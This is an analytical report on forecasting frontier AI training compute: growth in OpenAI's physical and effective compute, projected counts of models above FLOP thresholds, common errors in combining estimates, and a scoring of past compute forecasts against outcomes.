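Capacity accounts for nearly all the expected growth in physical compute, but allocation is the largest source of uncertainty. Even if OpenAI published its exact capacity for both dates, the range for physical compute would still be 1.8× to 4.6×. Better counts of data centres can therefore only slightly improve a forecast of a single run.

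The forecast also depends on how much reinforcement learning the run includes. If reinforcement learning grew from a tenth of the run's time to half, utilisation could fall by almost 40%, which would put it far below the range in the table. Widening that range to 0.6–1.15 lowers the forecast for physical compute to 2.4×, with a range of 1.3× to 4.5×.

The choice of software estimate matters even more for effective compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that software contributes 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. With that estimate, effective compute would grow 29× a year, with a range of 3.4× to 240×. Software would then account for over 90% of the variance, so a forecast of effective compute should report growth in physical compute separately.

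Treating the factors as independent is convenient but not quite right. A lab with more chips can run more experiments, which speeds up software progress. Strong investor confidence could also raise both capacity and the share of it that goes to one ambitious run. Positive correlations like these leave the median unchanged but widen the range:

| Correlation between factors | Physical compute | Effective compute |
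|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6–5.0× | 4.5–22× |
| 0.5 between capacity and software only | 1.6–5.0× | 4.1–24× |
| 0.3 between every pair | 1.4–6.1× | 3.3–30× |
| Perfect between all factors | 1.0–8.4× | 2.0–50× |

The last row's range comes from multiplying all the low ends together, then all the high ends. This common shortcut assumes that if one factor is at its low end, all of them are.

Some correlations are negative, which narrows the range. If chips arrive late, OpenAI might protect its largest training run by giving that run a bigger share of the chips it already has. A correlation of −0.5 between capacity and allocation would narrow the range for physical compute to 1.8×–4.5×.

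A forecast for a fixed date must also include the probability that the run finishes in time. OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026, so a delay is plausible. If there is a 25% chance that no larger run finishes by the end of 2027, the median falls from 2.9× to 2.5× and the low end of the range falls to 1×, or no growth.

Converting growth into FLOP adds much more uncertainty. A 120-day run that finishes in December 2026 would use the chips available around the end of October, perhaps 5 million H100e. GPT-4.5 used about 32% of OpenAI's chips while it trained, but the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to research and development has since fallen from 74% to about half, so 20% is a reasonable guess for a run now:

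5,000,000 × 0.20 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Growth of 2.9× gives about 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2027. If the starting figure is accurate to within a factor of 3 either way, the 90% range is 3.0 × 10²⁷ to 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, while the top of the growth forecast's range is 3 times its bottom.

### Comparison with the trend

The forecast of 2.9× is well below the industry trend of 5× a year. More than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale comes from run length, which grows about 1.4× a year in the trend but stays nearly constant in the forecast. Most of the rest comes from OpenAI's plan to expand its power capacity 2.2× in 2027, after tripling it in both 2024 and 2025.

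If the factors are treated as independent, the forecast gives a 5% chance that OpenAI's largest run will grow as fast as the 5× trend. That is probably too low for a trend that has lasted this long. If there is a one-in-four chance that labs keep lengthening their runs by 1.4× a year, the chance of matching the trend rises to about 10%.

A large gap can also mean that the inputs are wrong. If a forecaster can't name a factor that has slowed down, the outside trend deserves more weight than the calculation. The lower forecast for OpenAI has specific reasons behind it, but there is little evidence on run length, and OpenAI could exceed its own plans by renting existing chips.

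### Forecasting the number of large models

Forecasters can also apply the same factors to the whole industry. Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models will exceed various amounts of training compute by the end of 2028. They start with all the compute used for AI and divide it among models.

They considered two growth rates for the total. The training compute of all the models in Epoch AI's notable models database grew 6.3× a year from 2017 to 2023. AI 2027's compute forecast implied 3.4× a year, because the stock of computing power grows 2.25× and the share of it that goes to AI grows 1.5×. Kumar and Manning gave the lower rate three times as much weight:

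0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1× a year

They varied this rate randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and lowered the share used to train released models from 40% to 30% in 2027.

The next input is the largest model's share of each year's training compute. In the database, that share was usually between 10% and 50%. Kumar and Manning drew values between 5% and 50% from a lognormal distribution, which favours the lower values, because they expected more developers to train models near the frontier.

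They then divided the compute among models of different sizes:

share of compute used by models up to size m = m^k

Here m is a model's training compute as a fraction of the largest model's, and k is between 0.9 and 1.1, based on past years. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of the compute, and models in the next factor of ten down use 9%. Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times. Each run drew random models in each size group until they had used up the group's compute, then counted the models above each threshold.

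When k is 1, a short formula gives nearly the same results as their simulation:

new models above a threshold ≈ ln(largest run ÷ threshold) ÷ largest run's share

The calculation below starts from 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the total used by all the notable models of 2023. It applies growth of 4.1× a year, the lower training allocation from 2027, and a 16% share for the largest run, which is the midpoint of 5% and 50% on a logarithmic scale.

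| Year | All training runs (FLOP) | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10²⁶, formula | New models above 10²⁶, from Kumar and Manning's medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 8 | 7 |
| 2026 | 9.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 17 | 17 |
| 2027 | 2.9 × 10²⁸ | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 24 | 23 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 33 | 34 |

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 24 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148 for 2028. For 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, their median for 2028 is 165, with an interval of 103 to 306.

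Under this formula, the number of new models rises every year but not exponentially, because each fourfold increase in compute adds about nine to the yearly count. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest depends only on the largest run's share of compute, not on the total, which is why Kumar and Manning expect it to stay at 14 to 16 a year.

Model counts are therefore a weak test of a compute forecast. If the largest run in 2026 and total training compute were both twice as large as expected, the formula would give only four or five more models. The count depends much more on the largest run's share of total compute. For the same total compute in 2026, raising that share from 5% to 50% reduces the number of new models above 10²⁶ FLOP from about 31 to about 8.

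Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% intervals. The test was fairly easy to pass, because they had fitted the model to data from those same years. They also tried higher training allocations taken from *GATE*, but the published table of results is identical to the one for a test of different k values. At least one of the tables must be wrong, so neither is safe to use.

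Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the compute of the largest training run from investment in its hardware, hardware price-performance and run length. Together, these make the run's compute grow 4.6× a year in the median scenario. Investment rises from about $3 billion in early 2025 to $200 billion in 2030. The paper then projects the number of notable models released each year, which grows 18% a year to 162 in 2030, and distributes them by training compute according to the pattern since 2010.

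| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 7 | 10 |
| Start of 2027 | 24 | 30 |
| Start of 2028 | 47 | 80 |

The two forecasts are close at first but far apart by 2028. Compute is similarly concentrated in both, with the total for all training runs about five times the largest run in Epoch AI's forecast and about six times in the formula. The gap probably comes from models well below the frontier. Kumar and Manning's method gives about the same number of models in each tenfold range of compute, whereas Epoch AI's historical pattern has many more small models than large ones. As the frontier moves past 10²⁶ FLOP, more of those smaller models cross the threshold.

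Epoch AI's results also depend more on the number of models and their distribution than on hardware or run length. Its conservative scenario has about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027, and its aggressive scenario has about 80. Neither group's median counts every model, because the database leaves out many that aren't notable. Epoch AI estimates that at sizes 100 to 1,000 times below the frontier, the true number could be four or more times as high.

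### Errors in combining estimates

The 2.25× growth in Kumar and Manning's stock of computing power already includes 1.35× from more chips and 1.65× from better ones, so multiplying it by 1.65 again would count the better chips twice and give 3.7×. In the forecast for OpenAI, capacity in H100e already includes faster chips, so multiplying by the usual 1.4× growth in chip speed would wrongly raise physical growth from 2.9× to 4.0×. Comparing the result with the trend would not reveal the mistake, because the wrong answer is closer to the trend than the right one.

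**Mixing a stock with a flow.** In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's total AI computing capacity, a stock, doubles every seven months. Chip sales, with their nine-month doubling time, are a flow, so the two figures don't by themselves show a slowdown. On the forecast's figures, OpenAI adds 3.6 GW of power capacity in 2026 and 6.5 GW in 2027, so its annual additions grow 1.8×, while its total capacity grows 2.2×. Using the growth in additions instead of the total would lower the forecast for physical compute growth to 2.4×.

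In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* announced that the company had passed its goal of "securing" 10 GW in the United States. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) makes clear that these were signed contracts, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had signed 3 GW of them in the previous 90 days. Around the same time, Epoch AI estimated that Stargate's seven US sites had a planned total of over 9 GW, but that Abilene, the most advanced, was running at 0.6 GW. A forecaster who treated the 10 GW of contracts as OpenAI's operating capacity at the end of 2026 would expect that capacity to grow only 1.2× in 2027.

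Some contracts never lead to any capacity. ServerNews reports that TensorWave's plan to lease up to 650 megawatts at a Texas campus collapsed shortly before its deal with OpenAI, because the parties missed the deadline to complete the lease agreement. The Decoder reports that OpenAI paused a project in the UK and dropped one in Norway.

Treating a lab's total compute as one training run overstates the size of the run. Running 5 million H100e for a year at 35% utilisation would produce 5.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 15 times the run estimated for the end of 2026. Using an industry total causes a similar error. In the calculation based on Kumar and Manning's inputs, all the training runs of 2026 together use more than six times as much compute as the largest. The mistake is easiest to notice when the forecast is in FLOP, because a total and a single run may grow at similar rates for a while.

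## How past forecasts compare with outcomes

Several older forecasts of compute growth can now be checked against data. They were fairly accurate about how much hardware labs would have, but much less accurate about how much of it labs would use for a single training run.

### Scoring a growth factor

Logarithms are the natural way to measure the error in a growth forecast:

error = ln(forecast ÷ outcome)

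If compute grows 4×, forecasts of 2× and 8× are equally wrong, with natural-log errors of −0.69 and +0.69. Subtracting the outcome from each forecast would make the 8× forecast look twice as bad as the 2× forecast. Dividing the log error by the number of years makes forecasts with different horizons comparable.

A forecast with a range needs a score that rewards narrow ranges but punishes misses. For a 90% range, the standard interval score is:

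score = ln(high ÷ low) + 20 × (distance by which the outcome misses the range, in logarithms)

Lower scores are better. The range of 1.6× to 5.0× for OpenAI's physical compute scores 1.1 if the outcome falls inside it. If the outcome is 6×, that range scores 4.8, while a wider range of 1× to 10× would score 2.3. Over many forecasts, about 90% of outcomes should fall within the 90% ranges.

The last comparison is with a forecast that took no effort, such as assuming that last year's growth will continue:

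skill = 1 − size of the forecast's error ÷ size of the simple forecast's error

A negative result means the extra work made the forecast worse. Simple extrapolation can be hard to beat. The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that it has done reasonably well in neighbouring fields, as with Moore's law.

*Meta Models* (2026) illustrates the whole procedure, although it forecasts a model's loss rather than its compute. The researchers froze their forecast for an open training run, Marin, about five hours before the next measurement. Over 14 later measurements, their average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the Marin developers' own formula, and all 14 fell within the 90% ranges. This full coverage is weaker evidence than it seems, because even 14 independent outcomes would all fall within well-calibrated 90% ranges 23% of the time, and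 these came from a single run, which crashed 15% of the way through.

Forecasters should also name the edition of the data that will settle the question. Costa argues that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a measurement system.

### The slowdown that CSET expected

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extrapolated OpenAI's finding that the compute of the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5× a year. By the end of 2021, the trend implied a model trained with about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, costing over $450 million at Google's cloud prices. By June 2026, a single model would cost more than annual US GDP.

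Chips would run out at about the same time. By December 2025, training a single model would take every accelerator in every data centre three years. The trend was so steep that a tenfold error in the number of chips would have moved this date by only a year. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have broken.

The predicted break from the trend occurred. Had the trend continued to July 2025, the largest training run would have been almost 1,000 times the size of Grok 4's. But growth remained fast, at 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Heim, 2023) summarises a study of 123 models that found a doubling time of six months, or 4× a year, so the trend the forecast started from was probably too steep.

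The limits they described don't explain the break. GPT-3 was already at less than a fifth of the trend value, even though it cost only a few million dollars to train. They also reported doubts that developers could spread training over many more chips. The largest example they described used 4,480 GPUs, and OpenAI has since used more than 100,000. They gave no growth rate for the period after the break, so an error for that period can't be calculated.

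### AI 2027's forecast of capacity

In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast computing capacity based on the supply chain. It projected that the world's stock of chips would grow 2.25× a year and the leading company's capacity 3.4× a year. The table compares its figures for 2025 with later estimates, mostly Epoch AI's, and takes OpenAI as the leading company.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Error in logarithms |
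|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million | −0.11 |
| Growth of world stock in 2025 | 2.1× | 3.0× | −0.34 |
| Growth of OpenAI's capacity | 3.4× | 4.5× | −0.28 |
| Growth of OpenAI's share of the stock | 1.5× | 1.5× | 0 |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | $14 billion | $13.1 billion | +0.07 |

AI 2027's forecast of the world stock was close partly because two errors offset each other. AI 2027 started from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, well above the 6.7 million that Epoch AI's figures imply, and then predicted too little growth. It predicted OpenAI's growing share almost exactly, so the error in OpenAI's capacity came from its forecast of world supply. AI 2027 expected packaging and memory to limit production more than they did. The gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that world capacity had grown 2.6× in a year.

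The outcomes are estimates too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the total of 15 million that Epoch AI published in January 2026, which would make the forecast of 18 million too high instead of too low. That total is close to Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of September 2025, so it may have left out sales from the last quarter of 2025. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives growth of around 4× a year over 2024 and 2025, which would halve the error in the OpenAI forecast. If the spending-based estimate of 3.2× for 2025 is right, that forecast was slightly too high.

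AI 2027 gave two figures for the leading company's compute spending in 2025, $12.5 billion in one table and $16 billion in another. Press reports of a $16 billion cloud bill for OpenAI match the second, but someone scoring the forecast could justify using either figure.

Repeating OpenAI's 2024 growth of about 3.7× as the forecast would have given an error of −0.19, so AI 2027's skill on this measure was about −0.5. This comparison is a little unfair to AI 2027, because OpenAI had not yet disclosed its power capacity in April 2025.

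### Epoch AI's expectation for GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI would have many more chips. It warned that shortages of good data or reinforcement learning tasks might prevent the increase.

The expectation was almost certainly correct. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said the training run was its largest ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's Greg Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The PC Gamer article describes 100,000 server racks, but this appears to be a mistake, because each rack holds 72 chips and 7.2 million chips would be several times OpenAI's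 whole fleet.

Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at 90 to 120 days and $500 million to $1 billion. It gives no source for the duration, and the cost is just that duration multiplied by the number of chips and an hourly price, so it adds no independent evidence. At 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per Blackwell chip and 35% utilisation, the run would have used:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (90 to 120 days) ≈ 7 to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

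Even the low end is above 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most that Epoch AI's hardware estimates allow for GPT-4.5.

However, Epoch AI predicted only a direction, which is much easier to get right than a number. It also thought training compute would probably return to its old trend. At the midpoints of the ranges for both models, Astra used about 3.4 times as much compute as GPT-4.5 and came out 18 months later, so the compute of OpenAI's largest run grew about 2.2× a year. If Astra used 8-bit arithmetic and GPT-4.5 did not, the rate would be 3.5×, still below 5×. Another lab may have trained a larger model, but no one outside the labs has the figures to check.

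### Forecasts of individual runs

AI 2027 was much less accurate about training runs than about capacity. It forecast that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would finish by May 2025, but the largest model released by then, Grok 3, used about a third of that compute. It forecast that the next run would reach 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026. That is eight times the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known run by then, and about five times the estimate for Astra, which came out half a year later.

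AI 2027's errors came from training allocation and run length, not capacity. It assumed that the run would use about 650,000 H100e for eight months, whereas Astra apparently used about 250,000 for three to four months. The forecast therefore had 2.6 times as many H100e running for 2.3 times as long, partly offset by its assumption of lower utilisation.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, written in spring 2025, Vladimir Nesov forecast compute growth from known clusters. He compared the roughly 24,000 A100s used for GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips due at OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026. He forecast that the computing power of a frontier training system would grow about 160-fold in those four years, or 3.55× a year, and that the 2026 system would be large enough for a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

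His hardware forecast looks very good so far. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) puts growth in the single-site record at 3.3× a year. Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach about a million H100 equivalents, or 400,000 Blackwells, in November 2026. In September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "400K GPUs" were "coming online next" (The Next Web, 2026).

But Astra's 100,000 chips had only about 35 times the computing power of GPT-4's, so the hardware that OpenAI used for its largest run grew 2.4× a year. Nesov had forecast what Abilene could train, and a reader who treated his number as a forecast of the size of OpenAI's next model would have overestimated it by a factor of about five.

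A forecast posted online in 2024 made the opposite mistake about timing. It expected effective compute to grow 22× a year until GPT-5 and 4× a year afterwards:

before: 1.7 (software) × 1.3 (hardware) × 10 (investment) ≈ 22

after: 1.7 × 1.3 × 1.8 (number of chips) ≈ 4

The post argued that GPT-5 would need ten times as many chips as GPT-4, and that the power and buildings for another tenfold increase would take four years. Its author gave a marked slowdown in chip numbers only a 33% chance, and later added that the claim was probably wrong because labs could link several sites. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, so the fast growth didn't come before GPT-5. Physical compute then probably more than tripled in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, while the post's hardware and chip numbers implied growth of 2.3× a year. The post's main error was to assume that each new GPT would use ten times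 as many chips as the last. It projected 2.5 million GPUs for GPT-6, and Astra used about a twenty-fifth of that.

Astra is also a reason to doubt the worked estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's largest run at the end of 2026. That estimate assumed a million H100e, equivalent to Huang's 400,000 GPUs. Since these chips were still arriving in September, a 120-day run on all of them would probably finish in 2027. If Astra remains OpenAI's largest run at the end of 2026, the starting figure is more than four times too high. Growth during 2027 could then be well above the forecast 2.9× only because a larger run finished a few months late.

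### Announcements and delivery

OpenAI announced its Stargate project in early 2025 as a $500 billion initiative, with a goal of 10 GW in the United States by 2029. It reached 10 GW in signed contracts three years early, helped by a late addition of 2 GW from Amazon, The Decoder reports. Whether that much capacity will be operating by 2029 is not yet known. If OpenAI grows from 5.5 GW to 12 GW during 2027, it will pass 10 GW around October, though some of that capacity will be outside the United States.

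OpenAI's total has proved more reliable than its list of sites. The company paused a British project because of energy costs, dropped a Norwegian one and turned down an expansion in Texas. These decisions fit its stated approach to investment: SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, as saying that capital "is committed in tranches against real demand". Forecasters can therefore expect some announced sites to be dropped and others to replace them.

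Promises about chips due within months have a better record, though there are few to check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company would have "well over 1 million GPUs" online by the end of the year. Epoch AI's estimates of capacity and chip mix imply that it had about 1.1 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by then, plus any older A100s still in use.

### Forecasting platforms and expert panels

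Forecasting platforms have struggled for years to resolve questions about the largest training run. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus (2024), a public platform, gave a 90% chance that a model would be trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came out the next month, both above that level by Epoch AI's main estimates, so the forecasters may well have been right, but they received no score. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* (2021) closed in March 2025 but was not resolved immediately.

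Another question, Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, had a scale that was too short. It resolved at $178 million for its first year. In October 2024, the median forecasts for later years were $379 million, $873 million and about $1 billion. The scale ended at $1 billion, so the last median may be lower than what forecasters actually expected.

In December 2025, the consensus in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was an 81% chance that a US organisation would train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, and a 55% chance that a non-US one would. The US figure looks reasonable or even low, because Astra is just below the threshold if it used 16-bit arithmetic and above it if it used mostly 8-bit. The non-US figure is harder to defend, because the largest recent Chinese run with a compute figure, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used 1.5 × 10²⁵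 FLOP in September 2025. Growth of 5× a year from there would not reach the threshold until spring 2028.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* relies first on developers' statements and then on Epoch AI's estimates to settle the question. If Epoch AI stops publishing estimates, the organisers will consult experts. OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute, so the answer could depend on an outsider's guess about Astra's number format.

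The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters in a 2022 tournament how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They made their last updates on 31 October 2022, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and investment took off. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Most of the difference came from the inputs for growth in spending on the largest run and the fall in compute prices after 2025.

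Several forecasts remain open:

| Forecast | Claim | Can be scored | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 40 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2026 | Early 2027 | Probably too low; chip sales point to about 53 million |
| AI 2027 | Run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027 | Only if a lab discloses it | About 25 times the estimate for Astra |
| OpenAI's investor memo | Anthropic at 3–4 GW at the end of 2026 | When Anthropic gives a figure in gigawatts | Outside forecasts of 5–6 GW |
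| OpenAI's investor memo | OpenAI at 30 GW by 2030 | 2030 | 8 GW identified and 14 GW more in sight |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 81% and 55% chances of a 10²⁷ FLOP run | June 2027 | Astra is near the threshold |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Growth falls to 1.4× a year if funding stops rising | After 2028 | None yet |

The further 14 GW comes from a source familiar with OpenAI's plans, whom Key Context cites.

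### How much a few cases can show

We can't judge from these cases whether forecasters' ranges are well calibrated, because none of the named forecasts whose outcomes are known gave a 90% range for its main number. Even ten such ranges would be weak evidence, because a forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the outcome only 70% of the time would still have a 15% chance of getting at least nine of the ten right.

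The cases also aren't independent. The AI 2027, Nesov and Epoch AI forecasts all date from a period of about six months in 2025, so the same investment boom affected all three outcomes. Epoch AI also supplies most of the outcome data, as well as one of the forecasts. Well-known forecasts aren't a random sample either, since people rarely revisit uninteresting ones.

AI 2027 forecast capacity for 2025 to within about 30% of the outcome, but its training run sizes were three to eight times too high. The share of capacity used for a training run explains much of this difference. GPT-4.5 probably used about 32% of OpenAI's chips. Abilene reached 250,000 H100e only in December 2025, so Astra's run probably took place mostly in 2026 and used at most 14% of the company's capacity.

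A fall that large in under two years suggests a range of 0.7–1.4 for one year's change in allocation is too narrow. Using 0.5–2 instead leaves the median forecast for OpenAI's physical compute in 2027 at 2.9× but widens the 90% range from 1.6–5.0× to 1.3–6.5×.
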